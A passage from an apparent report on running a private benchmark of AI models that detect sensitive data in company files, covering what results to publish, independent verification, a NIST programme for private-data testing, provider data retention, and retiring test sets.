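| Scores by kind of data and model size, with confidence intervals | Summaries of common errors | The models' answers to individual files |
| Reviewers' agreement and refusal rates | | Any model fine-tuned on the files |

Publishing only totals also keeps the results from becoming a guide to evading DLP tools. If every model misses passwords in scanned forms, the makers of those tools should hear about it first and have time to respond. *The Menlo Report* observes that criminals may exploit a published weakness faster than others can fix it.

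Holding files back also keeps them out of training data, but it makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could examine the unlikely run of counts in the LLMSec-DB results because Dubniczky and colleagues published the results in full, along with their dataset and scripts. For a private test, two or three independent researchers should inspect the files and recalculate the scores under a confidentiality agreement.

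A neutral host could do this work. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on private data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The programme is partly for cases where the owners don't want their data distributed. Its first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. None covers private company files, though a seeded corpus would fit the programme's purpose.

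To test a hosted model, the tester has to send the files to its provider, which may keep them and train later models on them. A contract that forbids both reduces the risk, but only running the model on the tester's own machines removes it.

Even a well-kept test becomes less useful as developers learn from its results. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* used the errors on each of its first six test sets to revise its software, so it reclassified all six as practice data and created a seventh for the released version. Its test program blocks a second detection run on a held-back set unless someone gives a reason, and it logs every run. A group using the sample protocol could retire one invented organisation each year, publish its files without the expert rankings, and write a replacement.
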